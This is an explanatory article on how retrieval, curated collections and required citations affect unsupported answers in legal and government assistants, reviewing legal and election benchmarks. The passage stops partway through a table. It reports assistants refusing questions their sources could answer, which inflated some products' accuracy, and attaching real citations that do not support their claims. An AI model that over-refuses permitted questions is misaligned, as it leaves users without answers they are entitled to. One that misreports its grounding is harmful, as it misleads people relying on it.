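# Retrieval, curated sources and required citations in legal and public-service assistants: how far they reduce unsupported answers

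## How an assistant answers from retrieved sources, and how it can go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which described a system combining the knowledge a model stores in its parameters during training with an index of Wikipedia that the system could search when answering. Legal publishers such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters now sell research assistants built this way, and the British government runs one, GOV.UK Chat, for questions about public services.

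Retrieval is appealing because a general chatbot, which answers from its training or the open web, can invent law when asked a legal question. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe a New York lawyer whom a court sanctioned for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and quote a Thomson Reuters executive who said that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Whether that is true depends on what counts as a hallucination, which companies and researchers define in different ways, and on which part of the system is responsible for the reduction. Most legal and government assistants combine retrieval with an approved collection of documents and a requirement to cite sources, and each of these three measures addresses different errors.

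### A tenant's question, step by step

In an invented example, Ruth moved out of a rented flat in Leeds on 3 July 2026. Her landlord wants to keep £150 of her deposit for a stained carpet, which she disputes. On 24 July she asks a housing assistant when her landlord has to refund the deposit. According to *Tenancy deposit protection*, a page on the government website GOV.UK, the landlord must return the money within 10 days of the two of them agreeing how much she gets back. They have not agreed, so the 10 days have not started. The deposit stays protected in a government-approved scheme until they settle the dispute.

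Before Ruth types anything, the system has already split every page in its collection into passages, or chunks, because a whole page is usually too long and covers too many topics to match against one question. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, warn that very small chunks leave some questions unanswerable and very long ones bring noise into the answers. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes splitting pages into sections while preserving their heading structure. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, instead cut legislation into fixed blocks of 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 120, because articles of law vary too much in length to serve as units.

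An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system stores the vector with the text. The same model turns Ruth's question into a vector. Before this step, some systems use a language model to rewrite the question with context from the earlier conversation, because a follow-up such as "and if he won't agree?" contains almost nothing a search engine can use. GOV.UK Chat also sorts what users type, so that it can handle a greeting or a request for personal advice differently from a question that published guidance can answer.

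Semantic search compares vectors, often by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ruth wrote "refund" and the rule says "return", but the two words are close in meaning, so the right passage should score well. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight; the standard formula is BM25. It could miss the right passage on this page, because "refund" occurs only once, in a passage about landlords whom the tenant cannot contact. But exact terms matter in law, and keyword search works better there than one might expect. On the English text of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, Das and colleagues found that BM25 retrieved more of the needed material than a semantic retriever did. A hybrid system runs both searches and merges the results.

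Either way, the system keeps the *k* best matches, 10 in that experiment. A re-ranking step may then reorder them, using either a slower model that processes the question and passage together or facts about the documents. GOV.UK Chat uses the second method, weighting pages by document type so that current and relevant guidance ranks above, say, an old news item on the same subject.

The model then receives the prompt, one long text containing the instructions, the remaining passages and Ruth's question. The instructions typically tell the model to answer only from the passages, to cite the passage behind each statement, and to indicate when the passages do not settle the question. No mechanism enforces the instruction to answer only from the passages. It only makes some continuations more likely than others, and the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

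A good answer would give Ruth the 10-day rule, say when the 10 days start, and explain that they have not started while she and the landlord disagree. It would also link to the page and refer her to the scheme's free dispute service, which both sides must agree to use. The assistant may then run a final check. GOV.UK Chat, for example, screens the question before the model writes and validates the response afterwards. If the guidance doesn't fully answer the question, it offers a partial answer.

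### Three measures with different jobs

Retrieval means that the model is given text to use when it answers. Restricting it to a curated collection limits that text to an approved set of documents. Required citation means that each claim in the answer must cite a text. A builder can adopt any of these without the others. For example, a chatbot with web search retrieves pages that nobody has approved. Invented cases come about when a chatbot without search produces citations from memory.

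Retrieval can in principle remove errors that occur because a model never learned a fact or learned one that is now out of date. Magesh and colleagues compare it to an open-book exam. Asked for the year of an obscure case, a model without documents may produce a plausible year, while a model with the court record in its prompt can copy the right one. Similarly, assured periodic tenancies replaced assured shorthold tenancies on 1 May 2026, and a model whose training ended earlier can learn of the change only from a page supplied to it. However, retrieval does not ensure that the page is reliable.

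A curated collection can remove the second kind of error, which comes from sources such as a letting agent's blog, a forum post or another country's rules, provided that someone keeps the collection current. It also narrows coverage, so the assistant should refuse or only partly answer any question outside the approved documents. Curation restricts what the search engine can return, but the model can still add material it learned in training.

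Requiring citations prevents an assistant from linking to invented sources if the software accepts only links to passages it has just retrieved, though systems differ in how strictly they enforce this. A citation also gives the reader something to check. But a link can be real and still not support the sentence it is attached to.

### What goes wrong at each step

The collection may lack the answer. Ruth would want to know how long she has to take her case to the dispute service. *Getting your tenancy deposit back if you rent privately*, from the British charity Citizens Advice, gives the usual limit as three months from moving out. The GOV.UK page mentions only that there may be a limit, in the passage about landlords the tenant cannot contact. An assistant confined to that page has no figure to give and should say so. Barnett and colleagues warn that an assistant may still answer a question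 that is related to the collection's subject but not answered in it.

A source can also be there and be out of date. A copy of the GOV.UK page from April 2026 would tie Ruth's protection to a type of tenancy that has since gone. Clicklaw's *My Landlord Wants to Keep My Deposit*, a page for tenants in British Columbia, opens with a notice that the publication has had no updates since 2017 and that much of it will be out of date. Software that splits the page at its headings would put this notice in one chunk and the repayment deadline in another, and the model might see only the deadline. (As it happens, the 15 days it gives still match the province's current guidance.)

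An assistant can also retrieve the wrong passage, because legal texts resemble one another. Ruth's page contains the 10 days she needs, but also 30 days for protecting a deposit and 14 days for obeying a court order. Two of its sections have nearly identical headings about the end of the tenancy. A wider collection might add the Government of British Columbia's *Moving out of rental units*, under which a landlord has 15 days from receiving the tenant's forwarding address. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) reports that retrievers frequently took passages from the wrong document. This happened with non-disclosure agreements, and the project's legal experts suspected the cause was their standard wording, which is largely uniform apart from a few key details.

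A model can sometimes answer correctly even when the search has missed the relevant text. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted general-knowledge questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer them. When it did not, leading models of the time were still right in 35 to 62% of cases, mostly because they already knew the answer and sometimes because a yes-or-no question is easy to guess. *StrucChunk* (2026) therefore goes too far in asserting that no model can give a correct answer once the search has missed the relevant provision. Models would probably be right less often about the details of local housing law, which appear far less often in training text. Even when a model does answer correctly without the relevant text, Ruth has no source that supports the answer.

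A model can misread the right passage even when it is in the prompt. For example, it may take the 30 days allowed for putting a deposit into a scheme as the time allowed for paying it back. Das and colleagues traced far more incorrect claims to relevant passages than to irrelevant ones, and concluded that models tend to misinterpret or over-generalise good material. The size of the effect is uncertain because their measure treats a claim as incorrect whenever the reference answer does not support it, which includes true statements that the reference answer left out.

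The model can also answer from its training instead of the retrieved source. *Getting your tenancy deposit back*, published by mydeposits, one of the approved schemes, describes widespread confusion about the "10-day rule", which some tenants think runs from the day they move out. If that mistake is common in the training text, it may appear in the answer even when the correct passage has been retrieved. Magesh and colleagues see the same risk wherever a special rule departs from a general one that appears much more often in the training text.

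An answer can mislead by leaving something out, even when its source is accurate and almost everything it says is true. For example, "Your landlord has 10 days to return your deposit" doesn't say when the 10 days begin, so a tenant could complain before they have started. These omissions are hard to measure because counting the unsupported claims in an answer doesn't detect missing information.

Suppose instead that Ruth writes: "My landlord missed the 10-day deadline after I moved out. How much compensation can I claim?" This question has a false premise, which a good answer has to correct first. The page mentions compensation of up to three times the deposit, but for cases where the landlord failed to protect the deposit. An assistant that accepts her premise can combine the real deadline and the real compensation rule into a wrong answer. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*,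 Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) used a question that falsely assumed the GDPR requires firms to submit their assessments to a public registry. Many systems they tested built on such premises instead of rejecting them.

A citation can be wrong even when the text of the answer is right. A misgrounded citation is a real source cited for something it does not say, and this seems to be the more typical fault in systems that use retrieval. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) reports that legal systems without retrieval fabricated citations wholesale, while systems with it tend to cite real documents in ways that are anachronistic or incomplete. This is an improvement, but misgrounded citations are harder to catch, because a quick search exposes an invented case, while a reader has to open a real source and understand it to see that it does not support the claim. Even a citation that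 does support the claim may have played no part in producing it, if the software attached it after the model had written the sentence. Citation faithfulness means that the cited passage actually shaped the claim.

Finally, an assistant can refuse when it should have answered. Declining, or abstention, is right when the sources do not settle a question, but Ruth's question has an answer on the page. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether over 30 models refuse when the supplied text is flawed. Accuracy fell below 50% on tasks with several documents, and the models made both over-confident and over-cautious errors. Retrieval can also make models decline less often. In the tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Overall accuracy rose with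 retrieval, but the models also answered many questions that the passages could not settle. These models date from 2024, and the percentages will have changed since.

### Correct against grounded

Several of these failures look alike until one separates two properties. An answer is correct if it is true of the law or the service as it stands. It is grounded if the source it relies on or cites backs it, whether or not that source is right. Ruth could receive any of four answers:

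| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Within 10 days of you both agreeing the amount", citing the GOV.UK page. | "Within 15 days of getting your forwarding address", citing the British Columbia page. The source says so, but its rule does not apply in Leeds. |
| **Not grounded** | "Within 10 days of you both agreeing the amount", citing the British Columbia page, which contains no such rule. | "Within 10 days of you moving out", citing the GOV.UK page, which gives a different starting point. |

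The 15-day answer will pass a test that compares answers only with their sources. Comparing answers only with the law will miss a wrong link attached to the right rule. Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a narrower, legal sense that also requires the source to be valid authority for the question, so they would not count the British Columbia citation as grounding. They call any false or misgrounded answer a "hallucination", whereas one Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Two products that make the same mistakes can therefore have very different reported hallucination rates.

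### Counting the errors

Most recent tests break an answer into claims, the smallest statements that one can check on their own. "The landlord must return the deposit within 10 days of agreement" is one claim; "the dispute service is free" is another. A claim is unsupported if the evidence does not back it up, and contradicted if the evidence says it is false. Three rates follow:

- claim-level error rate = unsupported claims ÷ all claims
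- answer-level error rate = answers with at least one unsupported claim ÷ all answers given
- answer rate = in-scope questions answered ÷ in-scope questions asked

The share of answers that contain an unsupported claim can be much higher than the share of claims that are unsupported. If each claim has a probability *p* of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of containing at least one unsupported claim. With 20 claims and a 2% chance for each, that probability is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that 98% of its assistant's statements are supported, even if about a third of its answers contain an unsupported statement.

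Real systems behave much like this. Das and colleagues examined eight, including one that paired BM25 with GPT-5 and averaged 17.9 claims per answer on the GDPR questions. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one. The formula would predict about 24%. The actual figure is lower partly because errors cluster, with half of the flawed answers containing two or more. A system using the older Mixtral model had a claim-level rate three times as high, 4.7%, but averaged only 6 claims per answer, and almost the same share of its answers, 21.5%, were flawed. GPT-5's much lower rate per claim would therefore make little difference to someone who reads one answer and acts on it.

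The share of flawed answers also depends on which claims a study counts. Das and colleagues also report strict rates, which include only contradicted claims, and by that measure the GPT-5 system's share of flawed answers falls from 20.1% to 10.7%. Neither figure is definitive, because an unsupported claim may be true and merely missing from the evidence, and Ruth can't tell whether it is.

Refusals distort the picture in another way. Imagine an assistant that answers all of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A second assistant refuses 50 of them at random, answers the other 50 and gets 10 wrong. Measured over all questions, the error rate has halved, from 20% to 10%. Measured over the answers people actually received it is 20% in both cases, and the second assistant has also sent 50 people away with nothing. In general,

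flawed answers ÷ questions asked = answer-level error rate × answer rate,

so an operator can lower the left-hand side just by answering less. Magesh and colleagues found something close to this in two commercial products, which answered fewer questions than GPT-4 without the answers being significantly more trustworthy.

Refusing some questions makes the remaining answers more accurate only if the system tends to refuse questions it would have got wrong. Joren and colleagues tried to achieve this by combining the model's estimate of its own confidence with a second model's assessment of whether the retrieved text was sufficient. The system declined to answer when the combined score fell below a threshold. The share of correct answers among the questions it still answered rose by 2 to 10%.

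## What general chatbots get wrong on law and government services

Measuring how much retrieval reduces errors requires knowing how often a model errs without it. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of this for law in *Large Legal Fictions*. They sent more than 800,000 queries about United States federal court cases to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, none of which could look anything up.

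### American court cases from memory

The cases came from the district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court, with 5,000 from each level. The questions were of fourteen kinds. The easy ones asked whether a case existed, which court decided it or who wrote the majority opinion. Harder ones asked for a quotation, or whether the court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision. The hardest asked whether two cases agreed with each other, or what a case's central holding was (the legal principle it stands for).

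Nine of the fourteen questions have answers in existing databases, so Dahl and colleagues could check the models' answers against them. They called any mismatch a hallucination and did not count refusals, which were rare. On these questions, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in between.

The other five have no recorded answer, so the researchers asked the model each question twice, with its randomness setting turned up, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the two replies. If the replies contradict each other, at least one is wrong. This test misses mistakes that the model makes both times, so the resulting rates are minimums. The models hallucinated on at least 63% of the questions about central holdings.

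These rates are a poor guide to what a lawyer would have seen in practice. The cases were drawn at random from each year's published decisions, so they included many that people rarely ask about, and most of the models did much better on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. Many questions were also about facts that a database lookup supplies, and Dahl and colleagues expected systems connected to legal databases to solve such questions soon, or at least to mask the problem. Comparing a legal product's error rate on ordinary research questions with the 58% would therefore exaggerate the benefit of retrieval. Magesh and colleagues later made a fairer comparison by giving GPT-4 the same questions as the legal products. All four models are also now several generations old.

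Retrieval would also have to address the models' acceptance of false premises and their overconfidence. The researchers asked for the dissenting opinion of a judge who had not dissented, and for the year in which a court overruled a case that had never been overruled. The models often supplied an answer anyway. Llama 2 seldom did, but in many instances this was because it wrongly denied that the judge or the case existed. All four models were more confident than their accuracy justified. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.19, compared with 0.057 for PaLM 2, so its mistakes were harder to spot from its confidence.

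### Invented cases in court filings

A legal citation lists the parties' names, volume, series of law reports, page, court and year in a fixed form. A model trained on enough citations can produce a well-formed one for a case that never took place.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York lawyer's client was suing an airline over an injury. The lawyer asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported the claim, and the resulting brief cited several that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers could not find them, the judge ordered copies. The lawyer got the text of the supposed opinions from ChatGPT too, and his side filed it. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. That answer was very weak evidence, because the models that Dahl and colleagues tested tended to answer yes whatever case the question named. The judge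 sanctioned two lawyers and their firm with a $5,000 fine.

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material, most of it fake citations. It contained 1,352 cases by April 2026. By 10 October it had grown to 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill. The list grew by an average of more than four cases a day over that period.

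The list covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use remained an allegation. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on a chatbot without problems. The list's growth could come from more people using chatbots, from courts checking more carefully, or both.

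### British public services from memory

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer questions about public services. The research team, led from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, built the CitizenQuery-UK dataset from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. For each page, a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote questions in the voice of imaginary people of a given age, income, education and region, then used the page to write reference answers. To make the questions sound natural, the researchers based their style on real forum posts, mainly from Reddit. The dataset contains 22,066 pairs of questions and answers on topics including benefits, births and business tax. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs twice.

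The team then put questions to 11 models, without web search. Seven models received 7,355 questions each, and four ChatGPT models received a sample of 500. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into claims and judged whether the reference answer supported them. The score, F1@K, combines two quantities, where *K* is the number of facts in the reference answer:

- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
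- recall = supported claims ÷ *K*, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer to Ruth's deposit question contains five facts, and a chatbot makes eight claims of which four have support. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and the score is about 0.62. Five of the 11 models show the range of results:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Claims beyond the reference answer's total | Abstention |
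|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8.4 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

The typical answer scored well, but some scored very badly, and a person with one question cannot tell which kind they have received. ChatGPT 5.2's median and interquartile range imply that about three quarters of its answers scored roughly 0.86 or more. Since its mean was only 0.81, the remaining quarter must have averaged below 0.5.

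The Open Data Institute gives examples of the bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly answered that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. GPT-OSS-20B got the eligibility rules wrong for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

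The scores need more caution than these examples. The test counts a true claim as unsupported if the reference answer leaves it out, so long answers should lose points. Yet Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the longest answers and had the highest mean score. The scoring formula implies that at least 77% of its claims passed on average. If a reference answer held 10 facts, about 21 of Haiku's 27 claims would have to be supported by those 10. Either the answers were very repetitive, or the small model used as a judge accepted claims that the reference did not contain. Majithia and colleagues report that the judge agreed closely with human reviewers, but the human checks covered only 100 outputs from across the whole process. The judge was also one of the 11 models tested and may have favoured its own answers.

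F1@K can also reward repetition, although Majithia and colleagues chose it partly to stop a model from raising its score by restating one correct fact. Its recall term counts the supported claims in an answer, not the different reference facts the answer covers. An answer that stated one of five reference facts in five different ways would have perfect precision and recall but omit the other four. A high score therefore does not guarantee that an answer included the condition or exception that mattered.

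The models hardly ever declined to answer, but they had little reason to, because Qwen generated every question from a page that was supposed to answer it. Majithia and colleagues nonetheless see how rarely the models declined as a failure to admit fallibility. Testing whether the models decline when they should would require questions that GOV.UK does not answer. The test also counts a reply that only corrects a mistaken assumption as an abstention, although such a correction may be the best response to a false-premise question.

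In a second round, each model was first given three sample questions with answers. Six models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower, by between 0.006 and 0.045. The Open Data Institute suggests that models asked for concentrated answers do not prioritise GOV.UK over other sources. The differences are too small to support that conclusion, especially as the models were given no sources to prioritise.

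Since all the questions are synthetic, the scores are also a poor guide to how often real users get a bad answer. A real question may be vague or leave out a fact the rule depends on. The reference answers will go out of date as well, and a model that has learned a newer rule would then lose points for a correct answer.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers far fewer questions, but people marked the answers. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its first results cover 22 of those questions, some on contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots gave old figures or policies as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four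 nations, as Qwen did with the Scottish grant. Chatbots also gave inconsistent answers when questions were repeated, which a benchmark cannot detect if it uses each question only once.

### When the chatbot searches the open web

CitizenQuery-UK leaves search for future work, but many general chatbots can now search the web before they answer. This is a form of RAG that draws on the whole web, including official pages, old news stories and sites filled with machine-written text. Someone choosing between a general chatbot and a specialised assistant today is therefore often choosing between two kinds of retrieval.

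Search does not prevent basic mistakes about consumer rights. The British consumer organisation Which? tested AI tools and found them good at reading and summarising the web, but some got the annual allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, wrong. In the same tests, Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed, and ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Schengen countries, although it is not mandatory for UK residents, who need no visa.

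The 2026 midterm elections in the United States prompted more systematic tests. Voting rules are useful for testing chatbots because they differ between states, change between elections and have official answers. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models with web search switched on. In June they asked 15 ordinary voter questions, on matters such as registration and postal voting, about each of ten states in English and Spanish. They had first compiled a full answer to each question, including the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need, and verified it against official sources.

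In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were out of date and 6% were otherwise wrong. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. De la Fuente and colleagues count only the outdated and otherwise wrong answers when they say that 12% of answers could meaningfully mislead a voter. This figure is too low by their own definitions, because they class an answer as incomplete when its core is right but a voter who follows it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

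GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. One in five of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers relied on information from past elections, even though it could search for the current rules. All six models did worse in Spanish than in English, and only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete. The researchers asked each question only once. They chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the national average may well be better.

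*AI and Elections* (2026), by the American organisation States United, reports much better results. States United checked answers from ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google Search. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a verifiable factual error. In January and February 2026, there were none in 402 responses. The improvement is probably real, but the two rounds are not fully comparable. The second covered three states instead of six, and during the test Google began replacing its summaries with bare lists of links, which contain no statements that could be wrong. All 79 responses in one of the three test conditions were such lists, as were some in another.

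States United also did not count omissions as errors. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers. De la Fuente and colleagues would presumably have marked these as incomplete. At the other extreme, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error. An average of these results would be meaningless because the questions and marking schemes differ too much.

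The clearest evidence that the open web causes errors comes from the Washington Post. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots prepare guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them. ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that was not taking place. In many cases, the chatbot had cited a website that contained the false information and appeared to be AI-generated. Such answers are grounded in a source but still wrong, as was the one that applied British Columbia's deposit rule in Leeds. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged to get election information from trusted suppliers, but Schaul and Duncan still found serious errors.

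The Post's most quoted figure is that the chatbots failed to name an address's congressional district 48% of the time. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, calls this an error rate, but it measures missing answers. According to the same article, when the chatbots did name a district, they were wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides gave a wrong district.

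A curated collection would have kept the machine-written websites out of those voter guides. It would probably do less to prevent the errors that de la Fuente and colleagues found, because the chatbots in their test already drew heavily on government sources for ordinary voter questions. The researchers saw no clear relationship between the sources a model cited and the accuracy of its answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the two most accurate models, cited very different numbers and mixes of sources.

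## The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw research assistants

Most American lawyers look up the law in one of two commercial databases, LexisNexis's Lexis or Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. An assistant that searches one of these has no machine-written websites to cite, and the companies made large promises on that basis. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, promised that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". Neither published clear evidence for its claim. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues from Stanford and Yale ran the first independent test of such promises, which a peer-reviewed journal published in 2025.

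### Questions and marking

The team put 202 questions about American law to three commercial assistants. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search broad collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only Practical Law, a library of about 90,000 guides, checklists and templates that the company's own lawyers maintain. For comparison, the team asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it anything to search. The questions were of four types:

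- 80 general research questions, such as "What are the four fair use factors?"
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or the date, for instance because federal appeals courts disagree or the law has recently changed
- 22 false-premise questions, one of which asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
- 30 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular opinion

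Magesh and colleagues filed the questions with an outside registry before testing, so they could not afterwards pick questions the products got wrong. They later reworded a few. Excluding those lowers GPT-4's error rate by four percentage points and the products' rates by one or two.

People with legal expertise marked every answer by hand. They first looked for false statements, and a single one made the whole answer incorrect, even if it concerned a side issue. If they found none, they checked whether the cited sources supported the key statements. Each answer then fell into one of three groups:

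- **Accurate:** everything in it is true, and valid sources support the key statements.
- **Incomplete:** the assistant refused, gave irrelevant information, or made a true key statement without citing anything for it.
- **Hallucinated:** the answer contains a false statement, or it cites a source that does not support the claim or does not apply.

A true statement with a misgrounded citation therefore counts as a hallucination. The study's example is an answer that says the Constitution protects the right to same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The statement is correct, but the citation falsely implies that *Miranda* supports it. The study would classify the same statement as incomplete if it had no citation.

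The researchers counted an answer that covered only part of the question as correct if everything in it was true, so the hallucination rates exclude many answers that omitted an exception or a condition.

To check the marking, a fourth person marked 48 of the answers again without seeing the original marks, and agreed on 85.4% of them. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the team also calculated Cohen's kappa:

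κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The markers' kappa was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies a chance agreement of about 37%. Because the markers disagreed on one answer in seven, their marks cannot settle a difference of two or three points between products, but most of the differences that matter in this study are much larger.

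### Error rates with and without the refusals

The first three columns below break down each system's 202 answers. The last column gives the hallucinated share of each system's answers after excluding incomplete ones.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
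| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 questions, but Lexis+ AI gave 131 accurate answers and Ask Practical Law AI gave only 40. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was low almost entirely because it often didn't answer. When it did answer, it hallucinated about as often as GPT-4, and at that rate it would have hallucinated on about 93 questions if it had answered all 202.

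A harder mix of questions does not explain Practical Law's result, because GPT-4's error rates come to about 42% when weighted to match the types of question that Practical Law answered. The last column is somewhat too high for every system, because the incomplete group includes some true but uncited answers that the user did receive.

Westlaw's result is also less impressive than its overall rate suggests. It hallucinated on 66 questions and GPT-4 on 87, but GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, 98 against 85. All of Westlaw's improvement in hallucinations came from the 30 factual questions and the 20 that asked how one Supreme Court case had treated another. On these 50, GPT-4 hallucinated 33 times and Westlaw 10 times, but 36 of Westlaw's answers were incomplete. On the other 152 questions, Westlaw hallucinated 56 times and GPT-4 54 times.

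Westlaw did especially badly on 20 questions that asked for a well-established rule, the kind a model is likely to have learned in training. It hallucinated on nine of them, GPT-4 on one and Lexis+ AI on none. On the 152 questions, Lexis+ AI hallucinated 25 times, less than half as often as GPT-4. So two products that both search large, professionally maintained collections can differ greatly in how much they improve on a model without documents.

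One reason for the difference is length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, about 31% of them would have been flawed instead of 21%, because 1 − (1 − 0.206)^(350/219) ≈ 0.31. In the test, 44% of Westlaw's answers were flawed, so length might explain a little under half of the gap. Length doesn't explain the errors of Practical Law, whose answers were the shortest, at 175 words.

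### Three wrong answers

Westlaw's assistant stated that a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain filing deadlines "jurisdictional", which means a court must enforce them even if nobody objects. The rules contain no such paragraph. The assistant seems to have taken the idea from a 1996 bankruptcy decision that its search had retrieved and presented it as the text of a rule. That decision is probably no longer good law, because in 2004 the Supreme Court held that a closely related deadline was not jurisdictional.

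The error in the second example is harder to catch. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law. The test came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. *Reynolds* describes the *Casey* test, and the model relied on that description. Lexis displayed a positive symbol beside *Reynolds*, drawn from Shepard's, its service for checking whether a case is still good law. Checking the status of *Reynolds* could not reveal the error, because the overruled case was *Casey*.

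In the third example, the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that legalised same-sex marriage. She had in fact joined the majority. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the assistant did not correct the false premise and attributed the supposed dissent to her views on international copyright, which had nothing to do with the case.

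The abortion and Ginsburg answers came from trial runs, and Magesh and colleagues left them out of the results, but the answers they counted include similar mistakes. Ask Practical Law AI also gave the undue burden test as current law, citing three Practical Law articles that all discuss its reversal, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The collection was up to date and the search found articles with the right information, but the model still got the law wrong.

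Lexis+ AI failed both questions about Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. When asked for his notable opinions, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case. The researchers suspect that the search matched the plaintiff's surname to the fictional judge's first name.

Such failures were unusual. Accuracy was higher on the false-premise questions than on any other type, and Lexis+ AI hallucinated on only two of the remaining 20. The marking helped, because these were the only questions on which an assistant could earn full marks by replying that it had found no relevant source. Ask Practical Law AI still did poorly, refusing or giving an otherwise incomplete answer to 20 of the 22.

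### Why the assistants got things wrong

All three products display the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with each wrong answer and infer what had gone wrong. They could not see which passages the model had received, so the shares below are informed judgements. The shares add up to more than 100% because a wrong answer can have several causes.

| Share of hallucinated answers in which | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
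|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
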